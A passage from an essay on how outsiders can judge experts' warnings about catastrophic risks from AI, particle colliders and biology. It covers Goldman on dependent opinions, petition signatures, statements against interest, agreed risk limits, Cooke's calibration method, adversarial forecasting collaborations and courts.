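Selection does not always make a warning this weak. Some people may join a field because they notice real signs of danger before others do. If so, the group would also warn more often when the danger is real. If it warned 80% of the time when the danger was real and 40% of the time when it wasn't, its warning would double the odds that the danger is real. To tell which case applies, a listener would need to know whether the people who worried early have been right about other things.

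### A thousand signatures

If two experts' warnings are independent and each multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by 5, together they multiply them by 25. Five such warnings would multiply the odds by more than 3,000, and a thousand would make almost anything certain. Signatures on a real statement raise the odds far less because signatories influence one another and use the same evidence.

Goldman shows how to correct for influence. Let X and Y be the events that a first and a second expert sign. Their combined effect on the odds is

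P(X | D) / P(X | not D) × P(Y | X and D) / P(Y | X and not D)

If the second expert copies the first, the second fraction is 1 and the extra signature adds no evidence. Goldman compares such people to the followers of a guru. Suppose instead that the second expert reads the first one's argument critically, and would then sign 80% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't. The second fraction is then 1.33, and the two signatures together multiply the odds by 6.7, well short of 25.

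Shared evidence limits how much weight a community's agreement can carry, even when its members think for themselves. Suppose a thousand researchers all rely on the same three experiments, which would look alarming 50% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. However carefully the researchers read them, their agreement that the danger is real can multiply the odds by at most 5, because misleading experiments would mislead them all.

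An open letter warning of a danger leaves out the researchers who did not sign. In a field of 20,000 where 10% would sign even if there were no danger, the organisers could collect 2,000 names. A letter with 1,000 names would then be unsurprising whether or not the danger was real, and would hardly change an outsider's estimate of the odds that it is. The share of researchers who sign after receiving a fair invitation is much better evidence than the total number of signatures.

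Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. If many knowledgeable people compared several gurus and picked the same one, their choice would give an outsider some evidence about that guru's judgement. Similarly, researchers who signed a statement only because they trusted Geoffrey Hinton would add little direct evidence about AI, but they would show that informed colleagues respect his opinion.

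Miller objects that Goldman undervalues discussion. Researchers who criticise and rely on one another's work often reach better conclusions than they would alone, although their opinions are no longer independent. A panel whose members have argued for a year may therefore deserve more trust than the same number of people answering a questionnaire, if it also reports their remaining disagreements.

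### Statements against interest

The last two rows of the table show that the rule about statements against interest applies to reassurances as well as warnings. A group that depends on a danger seldom calls it small, so its reassurance is informative. For the same reason, a drug company's unfavourable study of its own drug would deserve particular attention.

The rule works only if the statement really goes against the speaker's interests. Particle physicists generally admit that their experiments bring no financial return, but this seemingly damaging admission can help them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* quotes the judge Richard Posner, who noticed that it leaves critics with no benefits to measure, so they can't show that the costs exceed the benefits. The extinction warning in Anthropic's prospectus also serves the speaker's interests in part, because it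 protects the company from lawsuits.

When a speaker has mixed interests, listeners should ask how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. Few people would give up a job and future shares, as Jacob Coxon did, to give a warning they did not believe, but an executive might call for a joint slowdown just to save money or improve the company's image.

Even when researchers speak against their own interests, as biologists did when they called for a pause in 1974, their statement is mainly evidence that they are sincere. Completely honest researchers can still be wrong. Suppose they would warn 60% of the time when a danger is real and 30% of the time when it is not. Their warning would then only double the odds that the danger is real.

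Kent criticised the CERN panel's reasoning about risk in a paper where he also thanked CERN for financial support. Criticising a funder makes him more credible, but readers did not need to trust his motives because they could check his arithmetic.

### Limits agreed in advance

Kent proposed settling acceptable risk limits in advance, which would stop scientists from choosing a standard that their own estimate happened to meet. He also wanted research on whether an experiment could meet those limits to begin long before the experiment itself.

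During the collider dispute, people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction would be acceptable if it were smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. A Brookhaven memo on the test dates from February 2000, after the physicists had published their limits. Even the limit from exploding stars, 2 in a billion per year, could not quite show that the collider passed. Kent also rejected the principle behind the test, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

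A limit is useful only if someone can measure the risk and someone else can enforce the limit. AI companies have no accepted way to measure the risk and, in most cases, no outside enforcer. Kent doubted that people would ever fully agree on firm limits, but he thought published arguments about them would still be better than relying on the personal standards of whichever scientists a laboratory consulted.

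### Assessors with no stake

Assessors with no stake in the answer would remove one source of bias, but they may be hard to find. CERN says half the world's particle physicists come there for research, and many of the others know physicists who do.

Outsiders may also lack the necessary knowledge, though how much this matters depends on the kind of mistake they need to find. Anyone who knew elementary probability could see that the collider could not be "safe" for 500 million years, but judging whether a strangelet would have a negative charge takes a specialist in nuclear theory. Sometimes the community itself lacks knowledge that another field has. At Asilomar, specialists in infectious disease could have told the molecular biologists more about how epidemics start.

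The Lewis review of reactor safety is the best model among the historical cases. Its mixed panel found some errors that had made the risk estimate too high and others that had made it too low. Despite its expertise and independence, the panel could not produce a better estimate because it lacked the data.

People who study catastrophic risk professionally are not neutral either. Cremer and Kemp, who work in the field, describe it as small and unrepresentative, and want it to include more viewpoints and make its policy advice more democratic. A panel whose members have opposing interests may be easier to assemble than one whose members have no stake in the outcome. It would also be harder to fool, as long as its members can publish their disagreements.

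### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts' judgments without asking about their motives. Each expert first answers test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. A well-calibrated expert's ranges contain about nine answers in ten. If they contain only four in ten, the expert is overconfident and receives little or no weight. The method also rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the true value with a range too wide to be useful.

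Cooke's method puts Goldman's advice about track records into practice. Analysts have used it for nuclear accidents and volcanoes, and in comparisons by Cooke and his colleagues, panels weighted by test scores have usually done better than simple averages on questions with known answers. For unprecedented catastrophes, it is hard to choose the test questions. An expert may predict next year's AI benchmark scores very well and still misjudge whether people could control a superintelligence. The method would also give little reason to prefer either experts or superforecasters in the extinction tournament, because their scores so far are about equal.

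Questions more closely related to the danger would make a better test. Researchers could predict how often a new model will break rules during safety tests, or how many planted violations a monitor will catch, and learn the answer within months. Good scores on today's models might not carry over to much more capable ones, but the test would at least identify experts who are overconfident about the systems they already know.

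### Asking opponents to explain the gap

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Hadshar reports that the concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

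The two groups still disagreed after weeks of exposure to each other's arguments. Matthews infers that the disagreement did not come from having different information or never having heard the opposing case, since their beliefs would then have moved more. The study, published as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, 2025), had only 22 participants, all chosen by the organisers because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how more typical researchers would respond.

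80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics in an adversarial collaboration saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. For them, part of the dispute was about timing. Outsiders can learn this from such a collaboration even if nobody changes their mind.

### Judging experts in court

Courts can order people to stop dangerous activities, but judges cannot redo the physics. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the law professor Eric Johnson suggests that judges examine the conditions in which scientists reached their verdict, including career stakes, loyalties within the group and who has power over whom. He also wants them to consider how complicated the safety argument is. Bias won't change a physicist's answer to 2 + 2, but it has more chances to affect the conclusion of a long argument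 with many assumptions. Anthropic's risk report would do badly on this test, as would most detailed arguments that AI will kill everyone.

Johnson's second proposal is to compare what experts say about their own work with what they say about other people's. The physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from black holes at CERN "essentially nonexistent". But when discussing the financial crisis, she argued that regulators must consider unlikely events with severe effects, and warned that experts can be short-sighted and have conflicts of interest. The contrast is a reason to question her confidence about the collider, but it does not prove a double standard, because cosmic rays provide evidence about particle collisions that bankers did not have about their new investments. Randall also admitted she did not quite know how to deal with the limits of relying on experts.

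Johnson offers no evidence that courts using these methods would make better decisions, and a court that stops an experiment can also keep people from learning whether it was dangerous. If opponents of recombinant DNA had won their lawsuit over the mouse experiment, outsiders would have lost evidence about the danger that did not depend on trusting the biologists' opinion.
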